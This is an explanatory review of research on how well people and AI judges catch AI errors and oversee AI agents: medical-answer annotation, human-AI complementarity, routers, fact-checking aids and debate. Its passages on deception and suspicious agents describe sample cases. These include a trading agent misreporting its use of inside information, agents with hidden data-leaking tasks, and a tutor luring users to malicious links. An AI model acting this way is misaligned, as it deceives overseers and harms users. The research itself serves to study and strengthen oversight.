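Low catch rates are enough to explain why the annotators unanimously flagged so few sections. If each annotator independently catches 20% of errors, two will both catch a given error 4% of the time, and three will all catch it less than 1% of the time. A developer who trusted only unanimous verdicts would conclude that 0.4% of the sections contained errors.

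The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-5 as an AI judge to look for factual errors in each section. They used its flags only to select sections for adjudication, a second review that decides disputed cases. Altogether, 834 sections went to adjudicators.

| Reason for adjudication | Sections |
|---|---|
| The annotators disagreed | 402 |
| Only the AI judge flagged an error | 389 |
| The chatbot had instructions to include an error, but nobody found one | 35 |
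| All the annotators flagged an error, but the AI judge didn't | 8 |

No first-pass annotator had flagged anything in 424 of these sections, so even the any-flag rule would have missed whatever errors they contained.

### What two kinds of adjudicator decided

Cecil and Freedman recruited both groups of adjudicators through Prolific. The first group were 21 medical experts from Prolific's general practitioner category, paid $130 an hour. They judged each section from their own knowledge or said they would need to do research. They then read the comments from the annotators or the AI judge, without being told which came from an AI, and could change their minds. The second group were 156 people who had passed Prolific's fact-checking tests, at a suggested rate of $30 an hour. They didn't need medical training, but had to look for a trustworthy source and explain how it supported or contradicted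 the section.

The general practitioners found errors in 692 of the 834 sections (83%), and the fact-checkers in 596 (71%). The researchers had selected the sections for signs of an error, so these percentages aren't error rates for chatbot answers. The table shows how the first-pass annotators and the AI judge did when measured against the adjudicators' verdicts. Sections that nobody disputed kept their original label.

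| | General practitioners as reference | Fact-checkers as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, individual annotators | 21% | 20% |
| Catch rate, AI judge | 71% | 80% |
| Share of flags that were right, annotators | 87% | 75% |
| Share of flags that were right, AI judge | 90% | 90% |

Individual annotators missed about 80% of the errors, though most of the errors they flagged were real. The AI judge missed between 20% and 30%, including some that annotators had caught. It might have caught more with a different prompt, since the researchers had told it that errors were fairly rare and that it should be very confident before reporting one.

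The comparison favours the AI judge, because its own flags helped decide which sections the adjudicators saw. To check how much this mattered, Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 nine more times and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash nine times, without sending the new flags to adjudicators. GPT-5 typically caught 67% or 74% of the known errors, depending on the reference, and Gemini caught 59% or 65%. Both still did far better than individual annotators.

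Medical training did not seem to help in the first pass. The medical professionals caught only 11–12% of errors, compared with 22–23% for the students and 35–37% for the AI researchers. The groups reviewed different sections, so these rates aren't directly comparable. The professionals were also the only group not required to consult a source, and Cecil and Freedman suggest that they may have relied too much on what they already knew.

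Some of the misses also came from differences in the instructions. The first-pass instructions said that annotators didn't have to verify citations, while the general practitioners' instructions gave non-existent publications as an example of a minor error. About a fifth of the sections that adjudicators judged wrong had comments about citations. This can't explain most of the misses, however. The general practitioners' initial verdict was "major error" in 35% of cases.

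### How far to trust the adjudicators

The adjudicators' verdicts are uncertain. Two general practitioners reviewing the same section agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Much of this agreement would occur by chance because most of the sections they saw contained errors, and the general practitioners' alpha was only 0.05.

The comments also influenced the general practitioners. They found an error in 65% of cases at first, and in another 20% after reading the comments. In one section, a chatbot named ulcerative colitis as a possible cause of greasy stools. A general practitioner initially approved this, then read the AI judge's objection that the disease affects the colon and doesn't typically cause greasy stools. The practitioner agreed, explaining that the body absorbs fat further up the gut, and changed the verdict to a major error.

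In that case, the comment reminded an expert of something they could confirm. But the form required the general practitioners to give their second verdict "assuming the comments are correct", so some may have accepted objections they couldn't check. Nearly every section they had marked as needing more research ended up with an error label. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a persuasive but mistaken comment could mislead an adjudicator. The fact-checkers had some protection against this because they had to find their own evidence.

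Looking for evidence has a different weakness, because a search can fail even when the claim is true. Few people may have written about the claim, or the searcher may not have known where to look. In one case, a first-pass annotator objected to a chatbot's statement that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause lasting fatigue and dizziness in teenagers. The general practitioner found no error, but the fact-checker called the claim a fabrication because of a lack of evidence.

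To find out whether their own annotators were unusually careless, the researchers also examined MedExpert, an existing collection of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health in which specialists had marked the errors. General practitioners checked 65 sections that the AI judge had flagged but the specialists had left unmarked, and found errors in 78% of them. Some were trivial, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis (a test that samples the fluid around a fetus), but others could have been dangerous, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal afterwards. MedExpert's specialists used a narrower definition of an error, so they may have noticed some of these and decided they didn't count.

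### Searching for errors before deciding on them

These results suggest separating the search for errors from the decision about which flagged items are errors. An error missed in the search is usually never caught, while a reviewer can still reject a false alarm, so it makes sense to use the any-flag rule and choose searchers who are likely to miss different things. Adding an AI judge to a group of people may help more than adding another person with similar training. The decision needs fewer people, but they need more time, better sources or more knowledge, and a higher threshold for calling something an error.

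Under the any-flag rule, the three judges from the earlier example pass 194 of 1,000 outputs to an adjudicator, 66 of them wrong and 128 sound. If the adjudicator confirms 90% of the real errors and rejects 90% of the false alarms, the process catches 59 errors and leaves 13 false alarms, compared with 22 and 7 for a majority vote. The adjudicator reads only about a fifth of the outputs, but never sees the 34 errors that no judge flagged.

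Searchers also need to check an answer in small pieces. In Cecil and Freedman's study, most of the answers with three or more sections that annotators had rated fully accurate had an error in at least one section. A single rating for a long answer gives an adjudicator little idea where to look.

Adjudication can be expensive. If each section took five minutes, reviewing all 834 once would cost about $9,000 at the general practitioners' rate or $2,100 at the fact-checkers'. Sending the general practitioners every section that contained a claim would cost about $23,000. Each additional searcher also raises the cost by adding false alarms. Fact-checkers could handle claims that a published source can settle, and the doctors could judge those that depend on clinical experience.

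If adjudicators review only the flagged outputs, nobody knows how many errors remain in the rest. Adjudicators can estimate that number by reviewing a random sample of the outputs that nobody flagged. In the three-judge example, a sample of 200 would contain about nine errors. Cecil and Freedman didn't take such a sample, so the number of errors in the roughly 1,300 sections that never went to an adjudicator is unknown.

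## Paid raters with and without an AI assistant

Cecil and Freedman's AI judge found many medical errors that people had overlooked, but it also missed some that people caught. When people and AI models make different mistakes, combining their verdicts could give better results than relying on either alone, which researchers call complementarity. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 416 crowdworkers and two AI models. On questions that one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time when working alone but only 20.6% of the time when they could see Sonnet's suggestions.

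The crowdworkers came from a Prolific group that takes on AI-related tasks, and they earned $15 for a session of about an hour. Nine people answered each of 3,957 questions, three without help and three with each of two kinds of AI help, for a total of 35,613 judgements.

### How the researchers chose the questions

Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty existing test collections, looking for tasks that resemble the work of overseeing AI and have reference answers that are at least 90% accurate. They also required a trial model to score below 70%, because people can't correct a model that is almost always right. Many collections failed this last requirement. In one, for example, the model scored 95.8% at detecting hidden backdoors in programs.

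Eight collections remained. Some contained factual questions about cultures or about things people would normally have to search for. Others contained reasoning puzzles, pairs of chatbot replies to choose between, or questions about when the law or medicine calls for treating groups of people differently. In the rest, which were closer to monitoring, raters decided whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, or whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously.

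This selection lowers the models' scores. The results cover only questions that are hard for models, so they can't show how often people or models would be wrong in ordinary use. The models, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, are also no longer among the strongest.

For each question, the researchers took the most common answer among the three raters as the committee's answer and compared it with a model's most common answer in five attempts. Voting helped most on factual questions. Individuals without help were right on 71% of the questions that needed searching, and committees on 80%. People who get such a question wrong often give different wrong answers, so two people who agree are probably right. On the deception questions, the majority was often wrong, and voting raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

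### What people can add to a model

Shi and colleagues use four quantities to describe how people's answers relate to a model's:

- The opportunity is the share of all questions on which people are right and the model is wrong.
- The risk is the share on which the model is right and people are wrong.
- Accuracy on the model's errors is how often people are right when the model is wrong.
- Accuracy on the model's correct answers is how often people are right when the model is right.

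Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, and committees without help were right on 62.5%. Only the committees were right on 12.7% of questions (the opportunity), and only Sonnet was right on 15.5% (the risk). The committees were therefore right on 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong (12.7/34.7, using unrounded figures) and 76.3% of those it got right ((62.5 − 12.7)/65.3).

Accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong is similar to a catch rate, but the raters in this comparison answered the questions themselves and never saw Sonnet's answers. On a yes-or-no question, a committee that was right when Sonnet was wrong would have caught the error. If a question had many possible answers, however, a committee could disagree with Sonnet's wrong answer and still be wrong itself.

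If someone always knew whose answer to use, they would be right whenever either the people or the model was:

best possible accuracy = model's accuracy + opportunity = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

The largest possible improvement over the better of the two is the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, which here is 12.7 percentage points. Part of that can't be achieved, because many of the questions had only two possible answers. Someone guessing at random on those would be right on half of the ones the model got wrong, and no method could identify the lucky guesses in advance.

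People and models also tend to get the same questions wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, people would be right as often on the questions Sonnet got wrong as on the rest, and the opportunity would be 21.7% (62.5% of 34.7%) instead of 12.7%. Even so, people complemented a model better than another model did. The correlation between the two models' results was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and models. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did in seven of the eight collections, although Gemini was more accurate overall.

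### Two kinds of help

One kind of help showed raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short argument. Sonnet ranked the answers by its estimate of how likely each was to be correct, but raters saw them in random order without the rankings, so that they wouldn't just pick the first. Shi and colleagues hoped that seeing alternatives would help raters notice when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong.

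The other kind split each question into subtasks. Gemini answered every subtask several times and measured its confidence by how often its answers agreed. It filled in the high-confidence answers, which people could edit, and left the others for people to complete. Gemini then either combined the answers into a final one for the rater to review or split the unresolved parts further.

With candidate answers, people's accuracy on Sonnet's errors fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while their accuracy on its correct answers rose by 7.3 percentage points to 83.6%. Their total accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how often Sonnet was wrong or right:

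0.347 × 20.6% + 0.653 × 83.6% = 7.1% + 54.6% = 61.7%

The total fell by less than one point because two large changes nearly cancelled each other out. The table shows all four possible outcomes, calculated from the paper's figures.

| | People alone | People with candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| Only people right | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Only Sonnet right | 15.5% | 10.7% |
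| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% |

In 1,000 questions, people alone would correct 127 of Sonnet's 347 errors, while people with candidate answers would correct only 71. The highest possible accuracy from choosing between people's answers and Sonnet's would therefore fall from 78.0% to 72.4%.

Subtasks had a similar effect. People's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on Gemini's errors and rose by 11.5 points on its correct answers. Their total accuracy rose to 64.5%, slightly above that of people alone or Gemini alone (63.4%). This small complementarity gain came entirely from questions that Gemini answered correctly on its own.

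### Why people missed the errors

On the deception questions, Sonnet sometimes put a wrong answer at the top of its list and the right one lower down. Raters who picked an answer from such a list chose the right one only 11% of the time, and the figure for the pairs of chatbot replies was 16%. The rankings were hidden, but raters could apparently still tell which answer Sonnet had ranked first, perhaps because its argument for that answer was more convincing.

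In one conversation, a chatbot told a user that their demographic group was less likely to have eating disorders, which assumed that the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the chatbot said it had no information about it. The reference answer was "deceptive", and all three people without help agreed. Sonnet's argument for "not deceptive" was that the chatbot had truthfully said it didn't know. Its argument for "deceptive" was only that "one could argue" the earlier answer had implied a gender. Two of the three people who saw these arguments chose "not deceptive".

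Subtasks often left people with little to do. On the questions about cultures, Gemini had filled in 96% of them, so people mostly reviewed its work. Splitting a question could also mislead people who would have had a better chance with Gemini's answer to the whole question. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain kind of musician and 60 years after a film producer. Gemini named the right director when it answered the whole question, but its subtasks gave three raters different starting points, and each arrived at a different wrong director.

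### How strong is the comparison?

People with and without help took part in separate studies, and the available records don't show that the researchers assigned them at random. Some of the differences may therefore come from who took part, which is why the researchers call the comparisons observational. However, if the people with help were generally weaker raters, they would probably have done worse on the model's correct answers too, and they did better on those.

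Candidate answers always came from Sonnet and subtasks always came from Gemini, so the results don't show whether subtasks were more helpful in themselves or because Gemini produced them. Budget limits prevented the researchers from testing all four combinations of model and type of help.

It is also unclear whether the raters without an AI assistant used outside help. The instructions for the robot tasks prohibited it, but the other instructions the researchers checked didn't say whether raters could search the web. If some raters secretly consulted a chatbot, people alone would make fewer distinctive contributions than the study suggests.

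Shi and colleagues found and corrected two mistakes that would have distorted the comparison. Some questions had about seven answers from people without help and only three from people with it, which gave the larger committees an unfair advantage. On the questions about cultures, their software had silently discarded 25.8% of answers from people without help because of how they had typed them, but only 0.08% from people with subtasks, which made subtasks look much more helpful than they were.

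### Results by task

The table shows how often committees and models were right on the questions that the researchers held back for testing.

| Task | Questions | People alone | With candidate answers | With subtasks | Sonnet | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about cultures | 1,227 | 71% | 72% | 73% | 73% | 67% |
| Facts that need searching | 240 | 80% | 53% | 77% | 81% | 89% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 238 | 40% | 42% | 48% | 49% | 47% |
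| Which reply a user preferred | 412 | 46% | 50% | 45% | 53% | 49% |
| When to treat groups differently | 58 | 38% | 69% | 72% | 84% | 72% |
| Unsafe robot tasks | 511 | 85% | 83% | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| Deceptive messages | 371 | 47% | 42% | 48% | 47% | 43% |
| Suspicious agents | 106 | 61% | 66% | 72% | 69% | 72% |

Help raised accuracy most on the questions about bias, which concern when to treat groups differently. Both kinds of help raised it by more than 30 points. The researchers had written these questions from legislation and medical sources, so most crowdworkers probably lacked the knowledge to answer them. But Sonnet alone was more accurate overall than people with either kind of help. The set of questions was small, and only 13 people answered it without help.

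Candidate answers lowered accuracy most on facts that need searching, by 26.3 points over the whole collection. Sonnet could search the web when it answered these questions for the comparison, but not when it produced candidate answers for people, so the suggestions they saw came from a much weaker source than the table implies. This was partly a fault in the set-up, but the raters didn't compensate for it. People who could find the answer themselves 80% of the time did much worse when they had a poor list to choose from.

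### Unsafe actions by agents

In the robot tasks, crowdworkers without help rejected 89.7% of the unsafe plans that came with detailed instructions. This fell to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Their overall accuracy hardly changed because they also became better at approving safe plans. Help seems to have raised their threshold for flagging a plan.

People without help rejected tasks more readily than Sonnet did. On tasks that specified the objects and actions, they rejected 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet rejected only two that they accepted. They also rejected 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet rejected one that they accepted. Caution alone can't explain the difference between people and Gemini. Where the two disagreed, people were right more often on unsafe tasks (20 against 8) and about equally often on safe ones (13 against 14).

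Only 11 people judged the robot tasks without help, averaging about 175 judgements each, so a few unusually careful raters could have raised the catch rate. Some reference answers are also debatable. According to one, a robot should refuse to slice a potato without guidance.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, asked 22 people to supervise an agent as it used websites. The sites contained dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, such as pre-ticked boxes or hidden conditions. Each participant did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. They could let the recording continue or reject the agent's actions.

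Participants avoided more of the manipulation when they supervised the agent than when they did the tasks alone. For example, the share who avoided harmful default settings rose from 33% to 80%. The paper reports an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its figures show an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. Yet people said they noticed no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone. They often stopped the agent simply because it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Several looked only at the product or tab the agent had chosen. Such supervisors can prevent harm without knowing what was wrong, but may miss a manipulation when the agent seems to behave normally.

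### Deception by AI systems

On the deceptive messages, people alone and both models scored below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions. The researchers had chosen questions that a model found hard, but problems with the reference answers may also have lowered the scores. In one example, a trading agent told its manager that it had received inside information but had "not acted directly" on it. The reference answer was that the message wasn't deceptive, because it disclosed the tip. All three people without help agreed, while the three with candidate answers called it deceptive, which seems reasonable.

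In reports like this one, people were less likely than Sonnet to suspect deception, although they had been more likely to reject unsafe robot tasks. They were useful mainly for removing false alarms. They correctly cleared 31 messages that Sonnet had flagged, while Sonnet correctly cleared only two that they had flagged. Sonnet caught four deceptive messages that people missed, and people caught none that Sonnet missed.

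The reference answers for the transcripts of suspicious agents have a clearer fault. Each agent had an ordinary task and a harmful hidden one, such as leaking data. Shi and colleagues noticed that the labels seem to record whether the agent completed the hidden task, not whether it behaved suspiciously. In one transcript labeled "not suspicious", the agent had leaked the data. A rater who noticed the leak would have lost marks for correctly calling the agent suspicious.

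### Choosing whose answer to use

People don't have to see a model's answer for a developer to combine the two. A program called a router can collect both answers and decide which to use for each question. It helps only if it picks more of the people's corrections than of their mistakes:

accuracy with a router = model's accuracy + corrections it picks − mistakes it picks

Shi and colleagues tried three rules based on confidence. The first used the answer from whichever side was more confident. The second used people's answers whenever the model's confidence fell below a fixed level. The third used both confidence scores to estimate how likely each side was to be right. They measured the model's confidence in several ways, including asking it directly and checking how often its five answers agreed.

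They tested 260 combinations of question collection, confidence measure, model and kind of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. When all the test questions were pooled, the best rule for combining Sonnet with people working without help raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 68.0%, but choosing perfectly between their answers would have reached 79.1%.

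A model's confidence would have to separate its right answers from its wrong ones much better than it does now. On the measure Steyvers and colleagues used, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, stated confidence scored 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, and agreement within the human committees scored 0.64. Recalibrating the scores doesn't solve this, because right and wrong answers with the same score will still have the same score afterward.

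Some of the most useful corrections came when the model was completely confident. For 39 unsafe robot tasks, all five of Sonnet's answers were wrong and the people were right, but the router kept Sonnet's answer because ties in confidence went to the model. The router also made the opposite mistake on some logic puzzles, where it chose a wrong answer that two of the three people agreed on over a correct answer that the model had given less consistently.

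People are also not necessarily more accurate than a model when its answers are inconsistent. When no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, people were right in more of the disagreements about cultures (33 against 17), but Sonnet was right in more of those on reasoning puzzles (17 against 11). With Sonnet, the third rule used people's answers for 83 questions on which the simple comparison had used Sonnet's. This corrected 17 errors and introduced 16. With Gemini, the same rule never used people's answers, so it missed all 418 corrections they could have made.

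*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) supports the idea that this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones matters. It compared AI advisers that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When the adviser's confidence was more informative, people were more likely to end up more accurate than both the adviser and their own first answers. Each increase of 0.1 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale went with a gain of about two percentage points.

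Helping people first also caused a problem for routers. A router already used the model's answer on 60–70% of questions, so it gained little when people got better at agreeing with the model when it was right. It also lost some of the corrections they would have made when the model was wrong. On questions that the model got wrong, a system using people with candidate answers was 7.2 points less accurate than one using people without help. For subtasks, the loss was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. A developer would therefore need to test the whole system to find out whether help is useful, since people's own accuracy can rise while their contribution to the system falls. Showing people evidence without a verdict, or recording their answers before they see any advice, might preserve more of their corrections.

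### An earlier study with a wider gap

Shi and colleagues adapted both kinds of help from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). In that study, about 420 crowdworkers answered questions on specialist knowledge, searchable facts, long texts and deception. They could use the internet and AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. Committees answered 49.9% of 952 test questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

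The later study used other models and mostly other questions, and its researchers deliberately looked for questions on which models did badly, so its gap of about three points doesn't show that people had caught up. In the earlier study, people were furthest behind the model on difficult reasoning questions (30% against 62%) and graduate-level science (44% against 68%). They did better than the model on only one collection, which consisted of conversations in which an AI tutor might have a hidden aim, such as getting the user to click a suspicious link (83% against 82%).

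People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so choosing perfectly between their answers would have raised accuracy by at most 8.9 points over the model alone. The best router added 0.4 points, or about four questions out of 952. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small. On the deception questions, the model's confidence predicted whether its answers were right no better than chance.

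This study tested help only on questions where the model's confidence was low. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised individuals' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model alone (37.7%). Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Unlike in the later study, the suggestions didn't lower people's accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, but that accuracy had less room to fall because it was only 19.3% without help.

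People followed the model's suggestions 77% of the time when they were right and 61% of the time when they were wrong.

Subtasks helped with questions that required several separate searches, but none of the 17 deception questions ended with a right answer. In one conversation, an AI tutor discussed gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model split this into ten subtasks about weeds, plants and cats, and none were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues later had the model state the overall aim first and explain how each subtask served it. With this version, people judged 72% of the suspicious-agent transcripts correctly, compared with 61% without help. Other changes to the method and the model may also have contributed.

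Xu and colleagues also looked for patterns in the disagreements. In the tutor conversations, people tended to notice social manipulation, such as attempts to get a researcher's email address, while the model detected suspicious links and code. People were good at simple searches, and the model was better at connecting several facts. Shi and colleagues turned these patterns into instructions for an AI router that read each question and chose who should answer it. On average, the router did about as well as always using the model. The patterns came from one set of questions and mostly didn't carry over to another.

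### Evidence from other experiments

People often do better with AI help than without it, but still do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI on many kinds of task. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations.

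Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. Crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that neither pattern establishes a cause, because experiments with crowdworkers may also have used different tasks or systems. AI agents selected the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong.

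## Evidence, arguments and second opinions as aids to checking

The AI assistants described so far mostly gave people an answer, and crowdworkers who saw a model's candidate answers corrected fewer of its mistakes than those who worked alone. An assistant can instead show people evidence and let them decide, or argue both sides of a question. A person and an AI can also judge separately, and a second person can settle their disagreements. Each method has helped in some experiments, mostly on questions that people could already partly answer.

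### Quotations without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked crowdworkers to check single sentences written by Google's chatbot, then called Bard. The 1,918 sentences came from replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The reference answer for each sentence was the majority verdict of three raters trained in fact-checking.

The researchers also trained an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out relevant quotations, explains what they imply about each claim and labels the sentence accurate or inaccurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, used the most common label, and took the share of valid runs that gave this label as its confidence. The fact-checker matched the reference answer on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers, who could also search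 the web.

People could therefore add little except where the fact-checker's confidence was low. On 280 sentences its confidence was 62% or lower, and it was right on only 60.5% of them. Jain and colleagues compared ten separate groups of about 72 people on these sentences. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output with warnings that it could be misleading.

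| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's label was right | Accuracy when the AI's label was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's explanation and label | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% can be calculated from the other two figures in its row. A wrong label could mean that the fact-checker had either passed a false sentence or rejected a true one, so the 45% isn't a catch rate.

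Quotations helped people when the fact-checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the explanation and label helped more when it was right but did a lot of harm when it was wrong. Also showing participants the fact-checker's low confidence didn't prevent this harm. The label alone caused no statistically significant drop.

A likely reason is that the fact-checker sometimes found the right passage but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who sees only the passage can still reach the right conclusion, whereas an explanation gives them one already drawn. The researchers suggest this but didn't check how often the quotations were sound when the label was wrong. Liao and Sundar's verification button also gave users a ready-made conclusion.

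Search results without selected quotations made no difference (68.7% overall), although people spent longest on them. The AI apparently helped by choosing what people read. But Wen and colleagues' model learned to pick real sentences that seemed to support wrong answers, so quotations may be much less safe if the AI that selects them has learned to persuade.

The benefit was also modest and didn't last. When participants were offered a bonus for accuracy, those who saw quotations were not significantly more accurate than those without help (72.4% against 68.9%). The researchers tested the same pool of crowdworkers again after more practice. Their accuracy without help on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%, and quotations no longer improved it. Seeing the full output, including the confidence score, lowered it to 70.0%.

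Even so, people were useful when they judged only the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. Replacing its labels on those sentences with the majority vote of people without help raised accuracy over all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% to 89.3%. When people had quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%, or about 70 fewer mistakes than the fact-checker made alone. Some of that gain may have come from practice, and the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on. Shi and colleagues saw much smaller gains from similar rules, probably because their models' confidence predicted mistakes less well.

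### Critiques and debate

Quotations help only if the answer is written down somewhere. For harder questions, Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, in which two copies of an AI argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides which is right. This works only if true arguments tend to be more persuasive than false ones. Early results were mixed, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Short debates did not help judges answer questions about long passages. Debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see, but without that advantage it didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone. Other researchers have trained AI models to criticise outputs. Jain and colleagues report that OpenAI's CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working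 with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Some recent results are more encouraging. Carro and colleagues asked people to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. A single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong statement half the time, made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When several people judged the same debate and the researchers weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19 judged claims with 70.1% accuracy after a debate.

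Debate clearly corrected some false beliefs in the first of these experiments. But the researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic, which left more room for improvement. Individuals still ended up only about eight percentage points above chance. An adviser that is wrong half the time is also easier to outperform than a real chatbot, which is usually right.

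### Answering what you know and copying the rest

In one of the best-known positive results, Bowman and colleagues (2022) let people question an unreliable chatbot before answering multiple-choice questions, without using debates or critiques. These people did better than either the chatbot or people working alone. Participants said they cross-examined the chatbot and asked it for specific facts, and the researchers thought this had helped.

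Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and suggest a simpler explanation, that people may have answered the questions they knew and otherwise deferred to the chatbot. On questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages, while those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger chatbot showed the same pattern.

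A chatbot can improve a person's score even if they don't evaluate any of its arguments. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone knows 40% of the answers on a test with four options per question and guesses the rest, scoring 55% on average. The chatbot is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers what they know and copies the chatbot on everything else, they score 76% on average (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60). If a better chatbot also knows everything the person knows, they can do no better than copy all its answers.

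The number of messages is only indirect evidence for this strategy, because hard questions may have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The strategy also can't explain why people with a chatbot did better on questions about long stories, which they had no time to read in full. On those questions, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

### Reading both sides first

The researchers wanted to see whether people could judge a chatbot's answers without much knowledge of their own, so they chose questions with two possible answers on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the extended version of the paper, describes the first experiment in full. The 192 participants, recruited through Prolific, each answered four questions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly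 when asked directly.

Participants first gave their own answers, which were right 55% of the time. After reading advice on how to catch the chatbot's mistakes, they then questioned it and could change their answers. Half of them first read two arguments by the chatbot, one for each answer, knowing that at least one had to be flawed.

Accuracy rose to 71%, still lower than the chatbot's 75%. People who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. However, those who had read both were significantly more accurate on the questions the chatbot had originally got wrong. They also moved less towards the chatbot's answers in general.

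Reading both arguments was the only condition in either experiment that clearly improved people's accuracy when the AI was wrong. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and each person saw only one question that the AI got wrong, so the result needs repeating. The probabilities people gave for their answers were also less accurate overall when they had read both arguments. Trusting the chatbot less is a disadvantage when it is usually right.

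Jain and colleagues similarly showed people two complete fact-checks, one arguing that a sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. When the AI was wrong, people who saw both were about as accurate as people with no help. This seems to conflict with the result of the chatbot experiment because the comparison groups were different. Jain and colleagues compared people who saw both sides with people who had no AI, while Recchia and colleagues compared them with people who only questioned the chatbot. In both experiments, arguments for both sides seem to have protected people from being misled by one-sided advice, but there is less evidence that they help people who haven't had any advice.

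Of the 192 participants, 72 correctly answered the question the chatbot had got wrong. In 20 of these cases, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. Another 12 people made a slip, already knew the answer, used an outside source or learned nothing useful from the chatbot. The remaining 40, only about one in five of all participants, reached the right answer by questioning a chatbot that was wrong. They got it to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or did both.

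### Research that made wrong answers more convincing

These participants had only the chatbot to consult and spent about seven minutes on each question. The main experiment gave people more time and access to the web. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, at $17.50 per question. For each question, participants gave an initial estimate, read an answer from GPT-4 and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final estimate. They knew that most of GPT-4's answers were right; the actual share was 75%.

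Half the participants also saw six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, it suggested looking up the exact meaning of a particular verb. The questions did not help. Participants who saw them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had copied GPT-4's answers.

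The research increased people's confidence in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Participants' comments suggest this happened because many took the absence of contradictory information as confirmation. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes.

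These participants became more confident in wrong answers as they learned more, whereas someone who weighed evidence perfectly should, on average, become less confident. They may have weighed the evidence poorly, although it can be reasonable to gain confidence when a search turns up no objections. But GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions, and the web pages people found on those may have been unusually misleading. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to know how people's beliefs about those 12 questions would change if they did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer.

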